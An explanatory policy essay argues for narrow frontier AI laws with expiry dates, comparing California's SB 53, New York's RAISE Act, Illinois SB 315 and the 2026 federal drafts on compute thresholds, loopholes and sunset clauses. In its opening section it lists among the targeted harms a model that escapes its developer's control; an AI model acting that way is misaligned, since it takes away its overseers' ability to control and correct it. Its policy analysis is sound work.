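# The case for narrow frontier AI laws that expire

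## What a narrow, expiring law for frontier AI would be

A narrow, expiring law for frontier AI would apply only to the most capable AI models, identify them by precise facts about how developers build them today, and end on a fixed date unless the legislature passed it again. The alternative is a permanent law with a broad definition meant to cover whatever form the technology takes later. Few people defend the whole proposal, so the case for it has to combine arguments from some lawyers and legislators for precise definitions with arguments from others for expiry dates.

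California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that all three require developers of the largest models to write and publish a safety framework, check their models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The laws address harms on a scale of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage, caused by a model that helps with biological or chemical weapons, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes with little human control, or escapes its developer's control.

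### Frontier models and training compute

Most frontier models today are large language models or descendants of them. To build a large language model, a developer has a program predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text and adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, observed that this fairly simple procedure yields surprisingly broad abilities, from translation to writing code. They added that the label "large language model" was already going out of date, because several leading models could handle images as well as text.

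Their paper gave an early definition of frontier AI as highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They conceded that this wording was not precise enough for a regulation. They suggested that, as a first step, regulators could look at models that took more than some very large amount of computation to train.

American lawmakers have since taken that route. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations.

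*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains the appeal of using training compute to define frontier models. More compute generally produces a more capable model. Regulators can measure and verify compute, and developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know whether a law will apply. The drawback is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk legislators care about.

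### The legal terms

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, depends on a fact that anyone can check, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, calls for judgment. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained one of each for roughly the same set of models. The standard covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical weapons. The rule, meant to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote something more detailed, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer could calculate whether a model fell under the rule, but applying the standard required testing and, probably, argument.

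A narrow definition names specific features of today's technology, so anyone can check the facts to see whether the law applies. The standard example is the 10^26 training-compute threshold. A technology-neutral definition describes a function, capability or effect, such as "any AI system that enables a novice to build a biological weapon". Narrow definitions are usually rules and technology-neutral definitions are usually standards, but not always. A law that covered every system scoring above a fixed mark on a named test would be technology-neutral and still be a rule.

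A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature acts. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that two members of the U.S. House of Representatives released in June 2026, has a sunset clause under which the section establishing a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation terminates three years after enactment. A legislature renews an expiring law by passing it again, with or without changes. For example, the June draft would extend the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which allows companies to share cybersecurity information without antitrust concerns, from 2025 to 2035, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

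A lapse is the period after a law has expired when no successor is in force. If an AI law ended on June 30, 2029, and its replacement took effect on January 1, 2030, the six months between would be a lapse. A coverage gap occurs when a law is in force but its definition misses a system that poses the risk legislators had in mind. American export controls on supercomputers developed a coverage gap in the early 2000s, when the measure of computing speed that defined a supercomputer stopped being useful.

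Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The June draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that this provision had already brought its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, significant pushback. A milder version, floor preemption, displaces only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does.

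### The argument in steps

The fullest defense of expiry dates comes from Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, recommends sunset clauses for AI laws in general and does not tie them to a compute threshold. *Legal Considerations* examines definitions closely and does not recommend an expiry date. Joining the two gives an argument that neither source makes, and it is best read as a reconstruction:

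1. Nobody can describe future AI systems well enough to write a legal definition that will fit them.
2. A precise rule about today's systems is clearer to the companies it covers, and easier for a government to enforce, than a broad standard.
3. Precise rules age. As the technology changes, they cover the wrong systems.
4. A fixed expiry date forces the legislature to replace a rule that has aged.
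5. Therefore narrow scope and expiry each repair the other's weakness. Expiry limits how long an outdated definition can do damage. Narrow scope limits how much law is at stake on the expiry date and gives legislators something definite to evaluate.

The claims about prediction, clarity and aging have decent support. *Legal Considerations* points out that developers often cannot predict a frontier model's capabilities before they build it, and may not know all of them afterwards. The paper also identifies the main way a compute threshold becomes outdated, which is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a powerful model can fall below the threshold. These points make it likely that any definition tied to present methods will need revision, though they don't prove that every broad definition will fail.

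The claim that expiry forces replacement is weaker, because the legislature can respond to a deadline by passing the same law again or by passing nothing. Frazier concedes much of this. He writes that legislators may win over opponents by promising an honest review later, but then the politics change, the evaluation omits important information, and the temporary law becomes permanent. He also warns that a vague sunset clause leaves companies unsure whether a law will survive and how far to adapt to it. He thinks these problems can be solved, provided that legislators set objective criteria in advance and independent researchers do the evaluation.

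Legislatures can also revise laws without a deadline. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The argument's fourth premise should therefore claim only that expiry makes timely revision more likely.

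Instead of relying on expiry to deal with an outdated definition, a legislature can let an agency update it, which *Legal Considerations* treats as generally faster than amending a statute. Changing a federal regulation still normally takes from several months to several years. Agency updates have also become legally riskier since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can reduce that risk by explicitly authorizing the agency to revise the definition.

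### Four possible combinations

A law's scope and duration are separate choices, and existing laws and proposals combine them differently. Seven weeks after the June draft, its sponsors introduced a second bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the 10^26 threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists no expiry date for the bill.

| | Ends on a fixed date | Has no end date |
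|---|---|---|
| **Narrow definition** | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (House draft, June 2026): 10^26 threshold; some parts end after three years | FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026): 10^26 threshold |
| **Broad definition** | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (proposed; the Senate removed it in July 2025) | EU AI Act (2024): covers general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" |

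The moratorium in the table is an awkward example of a narrow, expiring law because it would have restrained state legislatures and placed no duties on AI developers. The Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Still, it shows that a limit on regulation can have an expiry date as easily as regulation can. The June draft would put expiry dates on both, since its preemption of state law would also end after three years unless Congress reauthorized it, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.

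The EU law also has a narrow element, a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, which is one tenth of the American threshold. But crossing it only creates a presumption that a model is covered, and the European Commission can designate models below it.

### Two reasons to want an expiry date

People who favor expiring laws have different worries. Frazier worries about duties that outlive their purpose. His example, taken from the technology writer Timothy B. Lee, is the American requirement that long-haul truckers set out warning triangles around a stopped truck. The rule made sense when every truck had a driver, but a company with driverless trucks might have to pay someone to ride along just to put out the triangles. Regulators have yet to approve the obvious substitute, warning lights on the truck itself.

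The other worry is that a safeguard will remain in law after the danger has moved elsewhere. The supercomputer controls had both problems. Ordinary commercial computers became fast enough to cross the legal threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Later the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, according to *Legal Considerations*, "ineffective at best."

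Each worry leads to different drafting, and California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, addressed them at different stages. In May 2024 it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test guarded against stale protection because it would have covered smaller, more efficient models later. By the final version, the legislature had dropped that test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. This guarded against stale burdens because models would have fallen out of the law's coverage as computing became cheaper. The FRONTIER Act also does more to guard against stale burdens, since it allows a federal official to raise its thresholds by regulation but not to lower them.

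The same division applies to sunset clauses. Someone who worries that the law will impose outdated burdens will want it to expire if the legislature does nothing. If the worry is outdated protections, there is reason to want a deadline for review instead, with the old law staying in force until a new one replaces it. Both clauses could be called sunsets, but only the first would end the law if the legislature deadlocked.

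The length of the term also matters. At a panel in December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected that three years of preemption could stop states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Keith links the remark to the "Frontier AI Act," but the three-year limit comes from the June draft; the preemption clause in the July bill has no end date. Fiefia's objection to preemption applies equally to a narrow definition that nobody revises for three years.

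### The opposing view

Opponents of narrow, expiring laws can agree that nobody knows how future AI will work and still argue that this doesn't matter, because a legislature can name the harm it wants to prevent without foreseeing the technology. A law covering any AI system that enables a novice to build a biological weapon would apply to a giant language model, a small specialized model or a design not yet invented. A permanent law would also keep protecting people while legislators are busy or deadlocked, and they could still amend it at any time.

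Newsom made part of this case when he vetoed SB 1047. In the message that CSIS quotes, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. *Legal Considerations* also argues that a definition based on capabilities is more likely than a compute threshold to survive improvements in algorithms.

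A legal definition based on dangerous capability is hard to apply. Accurate tests of what a general-purpose model can do are notoriously hard to build, and researchers generally cannot run them until the model exists. A developer starting a training run could work out whether it would cross 10^26 operations, but it might not know whether the finished model would meet the definition.

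## Precise definitions compared with definitions written to last

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in almost the same words. California's definition came first, in Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025. It is the clearest working example of a narrow definition, but newer ways of building models are already making it harder to apply.

### The definition in California's SB 53

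The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), starts with a broad definition and narrows it in steps. Its definition of an "artificial intelligence model" would cover a spam filter, because it includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments.

Even the definition of a foundation model, which people usually treat as a bright line, contains a standard. A model qualifies if its developer trained it on a broad data set and designed it for "generality of output," and if people can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks. None of these three tests has a numerical threshold. A chatbot clearly passes and a chess program fails, but lawyers could argue about an enormous model trained only on scientific data.

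The law draws a bright line by defining a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. An operation is one basic calculation on two numbers, such as an addition (JOLT Digest, 2026). Integer and floating-point are two formats in which chips handle numbers. Because the law counts both, a developer cannot escape it by switching formats. The law also counts all operations equally, whether they are rough calculations on short numbers or exact ones on long numbers.

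California's law counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts at a task) and other "material modifications." According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers of most language models once used about a hundred times as much computing for the first phase of training as for everything after it. Around September 2024, new methods made the later phases much more productive, and developers began to expand them. A law that counted only the first phase would have missed a growing part of the total.

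The definition does not specify whether the count includes experiments before the main run or the computing another model uses to produce training examples. Lawyers could dispute both, since the statute lists what the count "shall include" without saying the list is complete. Computing that the finished model uses to answer users clearly does not count, because the definition concerns training.

The last step sets a revenue threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and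 report to the state on risks from using their models internally. Because the revenue can come from any business, a large retailer that trained a frontier model would have all of these duties. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would have only the first three.

### How New York and Illinois match it

New York's RAISE Act started with a different definition. As signed in December 2025, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. It also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of a large one ("knowledge distillation") if the computing cost more than $5 million.

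The legislature rewrote the law a few months later. The new text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's definitions nearly word for word and omits the distillation clause. The amendment also changed the test for large developers from spending on computing to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027.

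Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has the same three tests for a foundation model and the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical."

That is right for the large companies, but a difference in wording could matter to a small one. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing. Illinois instead covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. If a startup fine-tunes a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the count for the modified model includes the original run, so the result is arguably a frontier model. In California and New York, the startup still would not be a frontier developer if its fine-tuning used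 only a tiny fraction of that computing. Its status under the Illinois wording is less clear. An amendment before the Illinois General Assembly in May 2026 had a clause on who is responsible for modified models, but the enacted definition does not include it.

The three states differ more in what they require. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Only Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

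### Three invented models

Take a company with $2 billion in annual revenue and three models. All of the figures are invented.

| Model | Operations used in training | Covered? | Does the result fit the law's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large general-purpose model | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| B, a small model distilled from A | 5 × 10^24 | Probably not | Depends on how much of A's dangerous ability B keeps |
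| C, a model that computes heavily when answering | 9 × 10^25 | No | No, if C is as capable as A |

California's legislature said in the opening findings of SB 53 that it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. All of the law's duties clearly apply to Model A, which a large developer trained with twice the threshold amount of compute.

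Model B used only a twentieth of the threshold amount, so it would reach the threshold only if A's training counted too. A lawyer could argue that distillation is a "material modification" of A, but B is a separate model with its own internal numbers, so the more natural reading excludes B. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this the "distillation loophole" in its criticism of counting rules recommended by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

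Whether the loophole is a mistake depends on what B can do. If B can guide a novice through making a pathogen almost as well as A can, the law has missed what its drafters were worried about. But companies also distill large models into cheap ones that answer customer service calls, and counting A's training in full would make all of those frontier models. New York's original $5 million test was an attempt at a compromise. If training B cost $7 million in computing, New York's law would have covered it in December 2025, but the amended law does not.

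Model C falls just short of the threshold. Suppose it uses 10^15 operations on an ordinary answer but 10^18 on a hard question, because it writes out long chains of reasoning and compares many attempts. A hundred million of these longer answers would take 10^26 operations, more than all of C's training, but none of those operations would count towards the threshold. If its developer instead spent a little over 10^25 more operations on reinforcement learning, C would become a frontier model. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of generating answers, so the same kind of computing counts only during training.

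Something like Model C may already exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch also thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. If both estimates are right, OpenAI's best model that summer fell below the threshold. But the figure for GPT-4.5 is imprecise, and if the true number is twice as high, that model was above the threshold. Epoch also expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more training compute, so GPT-5 could be an exception.

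The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research group, expects that unless thresholds are updated, they will miss some dangerous models because of distillation, better algorithms and greater use of computing when models are run. It also expects them to cover large models that turn out to pose little risk. SB 53's findings acknowledge some of this, stating that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

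### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI maintains the main public list of large models, but it covers releases only up to about mid-2025. It estimates that two models are above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch labels the second figure speculative. A more recent Epoch summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26. Many leading models have no published estimate, so the number of models above 10^26 is probably higher than these sources show.

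Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated the size of the largest future training run from trends in investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one roughly as they had been in the past. Its median projection was about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The uncertainty is large. For 2030, it projected 61 models if AI investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

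These numbers leave out many models that a regulator would see, because Epoch counted only notable, publicly known models and treated all models built from the same original training run as one. The state laws require a new transparency report for each "substantially modified version," so there could be more reports than models Epoch counted. Epoch concluded that a government with a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

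Epoch's difficulties also qualify the claim that anyone can check a compute threshold. For many models, its researchers had to infer training compute from test scores, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The developer knows whether it used 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.5 × 10^26, but outsiders usually can't tell, and the three states don't require the basic transparency report to include the figure. The rule is therefore much less precise for a journalist or rival checking whether a company has broken it than for the company itself.

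### When precision is worth its cost

The usual economic account of rules and standards comes from *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow. Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, because someone has to do the research in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone it might cover has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it.

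A simplified version fits in one line. Let F be the extra cost of working out the rule in advance, and let s and r be the costs of applying the standard and the rule to a single case. The rule is cheaper over n cases when

n × (s − r) > F.

If writing a good rule costs $20 million more than writing a standard and saves $500,000 per case, it pays for itself after 40 cases. Speed limits easily reach that number, since millions of drivers face nearly the same question every day. A standard is better when cases are rare and differ from one another, because lawmakers writing a rule would spend money answering questions that never come up.

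The small number of frontier models seems to count against a precise law. Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes SB 53 as applying to a handful of companies. Their models are few and unusual, and they change from year to year. A regulator could study each one for less than it would cost to write a detailed rule about all of them.

A definition should be judged by how many developers have to work out whether the law applies to them, rather than by how many companies it covers. Every developer of a large model has to do this, including the many that the law doesn't cover. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of the American threshold. Nearly all of their developers can rule themselves out in a minute by looking at one number. Under a standard such as "capable of severely threatening public safety,"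 some of them would need tests and legal advice to establish that they were not covered.

Among the companies the laws cover, the cases are few and varied, and the three states rely on standards. A large developer must describe how it approaches catastrophic risk, but the laws do not specify what level of risk is acceptable or which tests to run. This combination of a precise rule about who is covered and looser standards about what they must do fits Kaplow's analysis quite well.

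Kaplow also warns against comparing a simple rule with a complicated standard. A rule may miss important cases because it is simple, and a more detailed rule could do better. The 10^26 threshold took little work to write because state legislators could copy it from President Biden's 2023 executive order. Nobody had to work out how to count distilled models or heavy computing at the time of use. A rule that handled Models B and C correctly would require that work, and developers' changes in method would require it again. The economic case for the present rule is therefore stronger on how easily it sorts companies than on how accurately it sorts them.

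### Fair notice

Defenders of precision also argue that people should be able to find out whether a law applies to them before the government punishes them for breaking it. This argument does not depend on the number of cases, because even if only five companies were involved, each would have a claim to know whether the law applied to it.

This argument is usually based on heavy penalties, but the state laws only partly support it. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6 percent of that revenue. The Supreme Court explained in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law, so a somewhat vaguer definition would probably survive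 a court challenge.

A less noticed part of the New York law provides better support for precise definitions. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule starting in January 2027. A company therefore needs to know whether it is covered before it begins training. If the definition depended on dangerous capabilities, a company could break the law by starting to train a model that turned out to have them.

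A single number also makes it easier for states to agree. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, the combined rules would be much harder to follow. It cites a Michigan bill that replaces the compute threshold with two spending tests, $100 million over the past year and $5 million for a single model. Those tests are as precise as California's, but they cover a different set of companies. The Reason Foundation's concern is therefore as much about uniformity as about narrowness, and three states could also agree on a broad definition.

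### The argument that narrow laws force a second look

A different defense of narrow drafting comes from surveillance law. Paul Ohm, a legal scholar who had worked on computer crime at the U.S. Justice Department, published *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* in 2010, when most people in his field thought such laws should be neutral. Ohm argued that new technology can change the balance between police power and privacy, and that a neutral law extends old powers to the new technology before any legislator has considered whether it should. A law that names a technology goes out of date with it, so if the government still wants the power, it has to return to Congress and make its case again.

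Ohm argues that the pressure to reconsider a law comes from its becoming obsolete, so it needs no expiry date. His argument is the closest in the academic literature to the claim that narrow scope and expiry belong together, because an outdated definition would work like a sunset clause with no set date.

The federal law on pen registers, devices that record whom someone is calling but not what they say, shows how a narrow definition can bring a question back to Congress. The 1986 statute described these devices in terms of numbers dialed on a telephone line. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress rewrote the definition to cover "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information," which extended it to email and web traffic. The old wording had only partly brought the question back to Congress, because prosecutors had already persuaded some judges to apply it to the internet. Congress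 also acted in a hurry, and it replaced the narrow definition with a broad one.

A less encouraging part of the 1986 legislation reduced the protection of stored emails once they were more than 180 days old. This made some sense when storage was expensive and people rarely kept old messages. By the 2010s people kept email for years, and hardly anyone defended the 180-day rule. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for a bill to remove it, but the Senate did not act. An outdated provision can evidently last a long time even when nearly everyone agrees it is outdated.

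The pressure to update a narrow law depends on who loses when it becomes outdated. If the law gives police a power and the technology moves on, the police lose, and they are organized and motivated to ask for a new law. If it instead protects the public from AI companies, the public loses protection, the companies have no reason to ask Congress to restore it, and most people won't know it is gone. Ohm's argument is therefore weaker for frontier AI than for police surveillance, and a fixed expiry date would have to supply the pressure that obsolescence does not.

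Brad Greenberg, also a legal scholar, made a different argument against neutrality in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), which uses American copyright law as its main example. Greenberg argues that neutral laws depend on predictions about technology, which their supporters think they avoid. In his view, the people who write these laws decide in advance how to treat machines they know nothing about. If they guess wrong, judges have to repair the law one case at a time.

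For example, the Copyright Act of 1976 gives owners control over transmitting their works to the public by any device or process "now known or later developed." In 2012 a company called Aereo began streaming broadcast television over the internet. It assigned each subscriber a separate dime-sized antenna so that it could claim to be making thousands of private transmissions instead of one public one. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo six to three, largely because its service resembled cable television. Congress could not have had a view about Aereo in 1976, so the justices had to guess, and the company learned how the law applied to its service only after building its business.

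### Evasion and the case for breadth

The Aereo case also supports broad definitions. The company designed its equipment around the wording of the law, and the court stopped it because the law was broad. According to the evasion argument, any precise line invites people to stay just outside it while doing what it was meant to prevent. Brookings reports that critics of SB 53 worry it rewards companies for staying slightly below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue.

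European law on genetically modified crops is a useful test because it mixed broad and narrow drafting. A 2001 directive defines a genetically modified organism broadly, as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. It exempts two named techniques, a type of plant cell fusion and mutagenesis. At the time, mutagenesis mostly meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping any useful mutants. About a decade later, scientists developed gene-editing tools that could make a chosen mutation at a chosen spot, which was also mutagenesis in the ordinary sense. If the exemption covered gene editing, companies could sell gene-edited crops without the safety assessments the directive requires.

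In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption covered only methods that breeders had conventionally used and that had a long safety record, a condition it took from the directive's preamble. The broad definition therefore covered the newer methods, including ones that did not exist in 2001. A court could not extend California's SB 53 in the same way, because no judge can read "greater than 10^26" to include 9 × 10^25, whatever the law's purpose.

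But the ruling also meant that breeders faced the full approval process for small edits of this kind, which many plant scientists thought were no riskier than the random mutations that the directive exempted. The European Commission did not propose lighter rules until July 2023, five years after the judgment. The broad law that had stopped companies from avoiding regulation also kept out products that legislators might have wanted to allow. Whether people consider this a success depends on whether they worry more about missed dangers or outdated burdens.

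The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defends breadth more cautiously in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006). He separates several aims that people often lump together as neutrality, including regulating effects instead of the means of producing them, not favoring one technology over its competitors, and writing laws that last. He supports neutrality as a starting point but recognizes that a law general enough to last may be too vague for people to know what it requires.

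Chris Reed, a British scholar of technology law, adds a distinction in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007). Some laws, such as the law of fraud, apply in the same way whatever tools people use. Other laws concern a particular kind of technology but are neutral among the ways of building it. The 10^26 threshold is neutral in this second sense on paper, since it does not mention any type of chip or model design. In practice it favors methods that get more ability out of less training, as Models B and C show.

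Fraud law can ignore technology because courts apply it to harm that has already happened. A frontier AI law is meant to impose duties before any harm occurs, so it needs an observable sign of which companies might cause harm, and every such sign is tied to a particular way of building AI. Broad wording makes most sense in the part of the law that names the harms, and the three states' laws are already fairly broad there. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with biological weapons, however a model provides it. But they apply that definition only to models above the threshold, so it doesn't cover Models B and C.

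### Colorado's broad law

Supporters of narrow laws often cite Colorado's 2024 law, which regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law had no compute threshold, so a bank with a simple scoring program could be covered as easily as a company with a large language model.

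Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 with stated reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026 (the date given by the law firm Alston & Bird). They replaced the law in May 2026, during xAI's lawsuit and the month before its duties were to begin.

Colorado's law is decent evidence that broad laws attract many opponents. It affected employers, banks, insurers and hospitals as well as technology companies, and all of them had reasons to lobby. A law that covers a handful of very large developers has fewer opponents, although they are rich.

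It is much weaker evidence on whether a broad definition can work. The law's duties had not yet begun, so nobody found out whether companies could tell if they were covered or whether the definition would keep up with new technology. The law was also broad in a different way from a technology-neutral frontier law. It covered ordinary business decisions, which companies make by the million, while a law about AI systems that could help someone build a biological weapon would affect far fewer people. Some of the opposition concerned the duty to prevent discrimination, which would have been controversial under any definition.

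New York's experience makes it harder to blame broad definitions when a law is rewritten. The original RAISE Act had a precise compute threshold, and the state still rewrote the law before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul's memo criticized the first version for imposing broad obligations without enough detail, a problem that a precise definition of a frontier model does not solve.

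## How a sunset clause works, and the 2026 federal proposals

New York's governor and legislature chose to rewrite the state's frontier AI law. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature passes it again, so legislators can't keep the law by leaving it alone. The clause can be a single sentence, but its drafters have to decide when the law expires, which parts of it expire, who judges whether it worked, what vote renews it and what happens to cases still open on the last day.

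The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, shows how these choices work in practice. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), dropped almost all the draft's expiry dates.

### What expires in the June draft

Anyone who read only the summaries could conclude that the draft's preemption of state laws expires but its duties on AI companies do not. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions a three-year limit only in the preemption section. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with state laws by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also gives an end date for the preemption but none for the transparency or audit duties.

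The U.S. House of Representatives draft bill includes the same sunset clause in its sections on transparency, audits and preemption. Each section "shall cease to have effect 3 years after the date of enactment" unless Congress reauthorizes it first, so the duties and the preemption expire together.

| Part of the June draft | After three years | In the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Ends | An Under Secretary of Commerce does similar work, with no end date |
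| Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | End unless renewed | No end date |
| Commerce Department's power to write rules on transparency | Ends | An Under Secretary writes the rules, with no end date |
| Independent audits | End unless renewed | No end date |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Continues | Not in the bill |
| Preemption of state laws | Ends unless renewed | No end date |

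The whistleblower section would stay in force after the duties it mainly supports expire. It protects people who report violations of federal AI law, and after three years companies would have far fewer federal duties to violate. But it would still help an employee fired in the second year for reporting a violation, since the employee could have up to six years to sue.

Because the draft has five separate expiry clauses, a renewal bill would have to amend all five. If Congress extended the audit section but forgot the Center, companies would have to hire licensed auditors with no official to license them. The Commerce Department's rulemaking power has its own end date inside the transparency section, so a bill that changed only the section's main date would keep the duties in force but leave the Department unable to update the rules. A single clause listing everything that expires would avoid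 both mistakes.

### Fixed dates and triggering events

A fixed date is easy to apply, but it may be unrelated to the reason for ending the law. A legislature could instead have a law expire when a specified event occurs. For example, the 10^26 threshold could expire once 50 models have crossed it, or once a federal agency certifies that smaller models have become equally dangerous. But someone has to decide whether the event has occurred. Companies have reason to dispute the count, and the agency may have reason to delay a certificate that ends its program.

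The June draft uses a triggering event for auditors' licenses. The Center would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to check whether a developer follows the law and whether its safety measures are adequate. The Center's director would have to revoke a license if changes in technology made the organization's methods obsolete. The definition of a frontier model would instead expire on a set date.

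A sunset clause can also combine a fixed date with triggering events. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional emergency order restricting a dangerous model. The order would lapse once the Secretary replaced it with a final order or a week had passed since the ruling on the company's appeal, and after 45 days at the latest.

### Who reviews the law, and by what test

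Under the June draft, the Center's director would report to Congress by January 1, 2028, and every year after that. Each report would recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" and identify gaps in the director's legal powers. The director would have to consult academics, companies, public bodies and open-source developers, and consider how easily a company can tell whether the law applies to it.

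This review is better than many temporary laws get, but the draft does not define success. It does not require reviewers to examine whether audits found problems that companies had missed, how much compliance cost, or whether dangerous models fell below the threshold. Frazier recommends an independent review, but the main reviewer would be an agency that closes on the day the law expires, which gives its staff a personal interest in renewal.

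Under the June draft, nobody outside the Center would have to report on whether the frontier duties were working. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditing agency, is an obvious alternative, but the draft instead assigns it a study of federal rules that hold back AI innovation.

### The vote that renews it

The draft has no special procedure for renewal, so Congress would have to pass an ordinary bill. The bill would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

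All of these requirements also apply to repealing a permanent law, which makes it hard for opponents to remove. Under a sunset clause, the law's supporters have to meet them instead, because the law expires unless they pass a renewal bill. Forty-one senators, too few to repeal a permanent audit requirement, could end a temporary one by blocking its renewal, without persuading anyone else that the law had failed.

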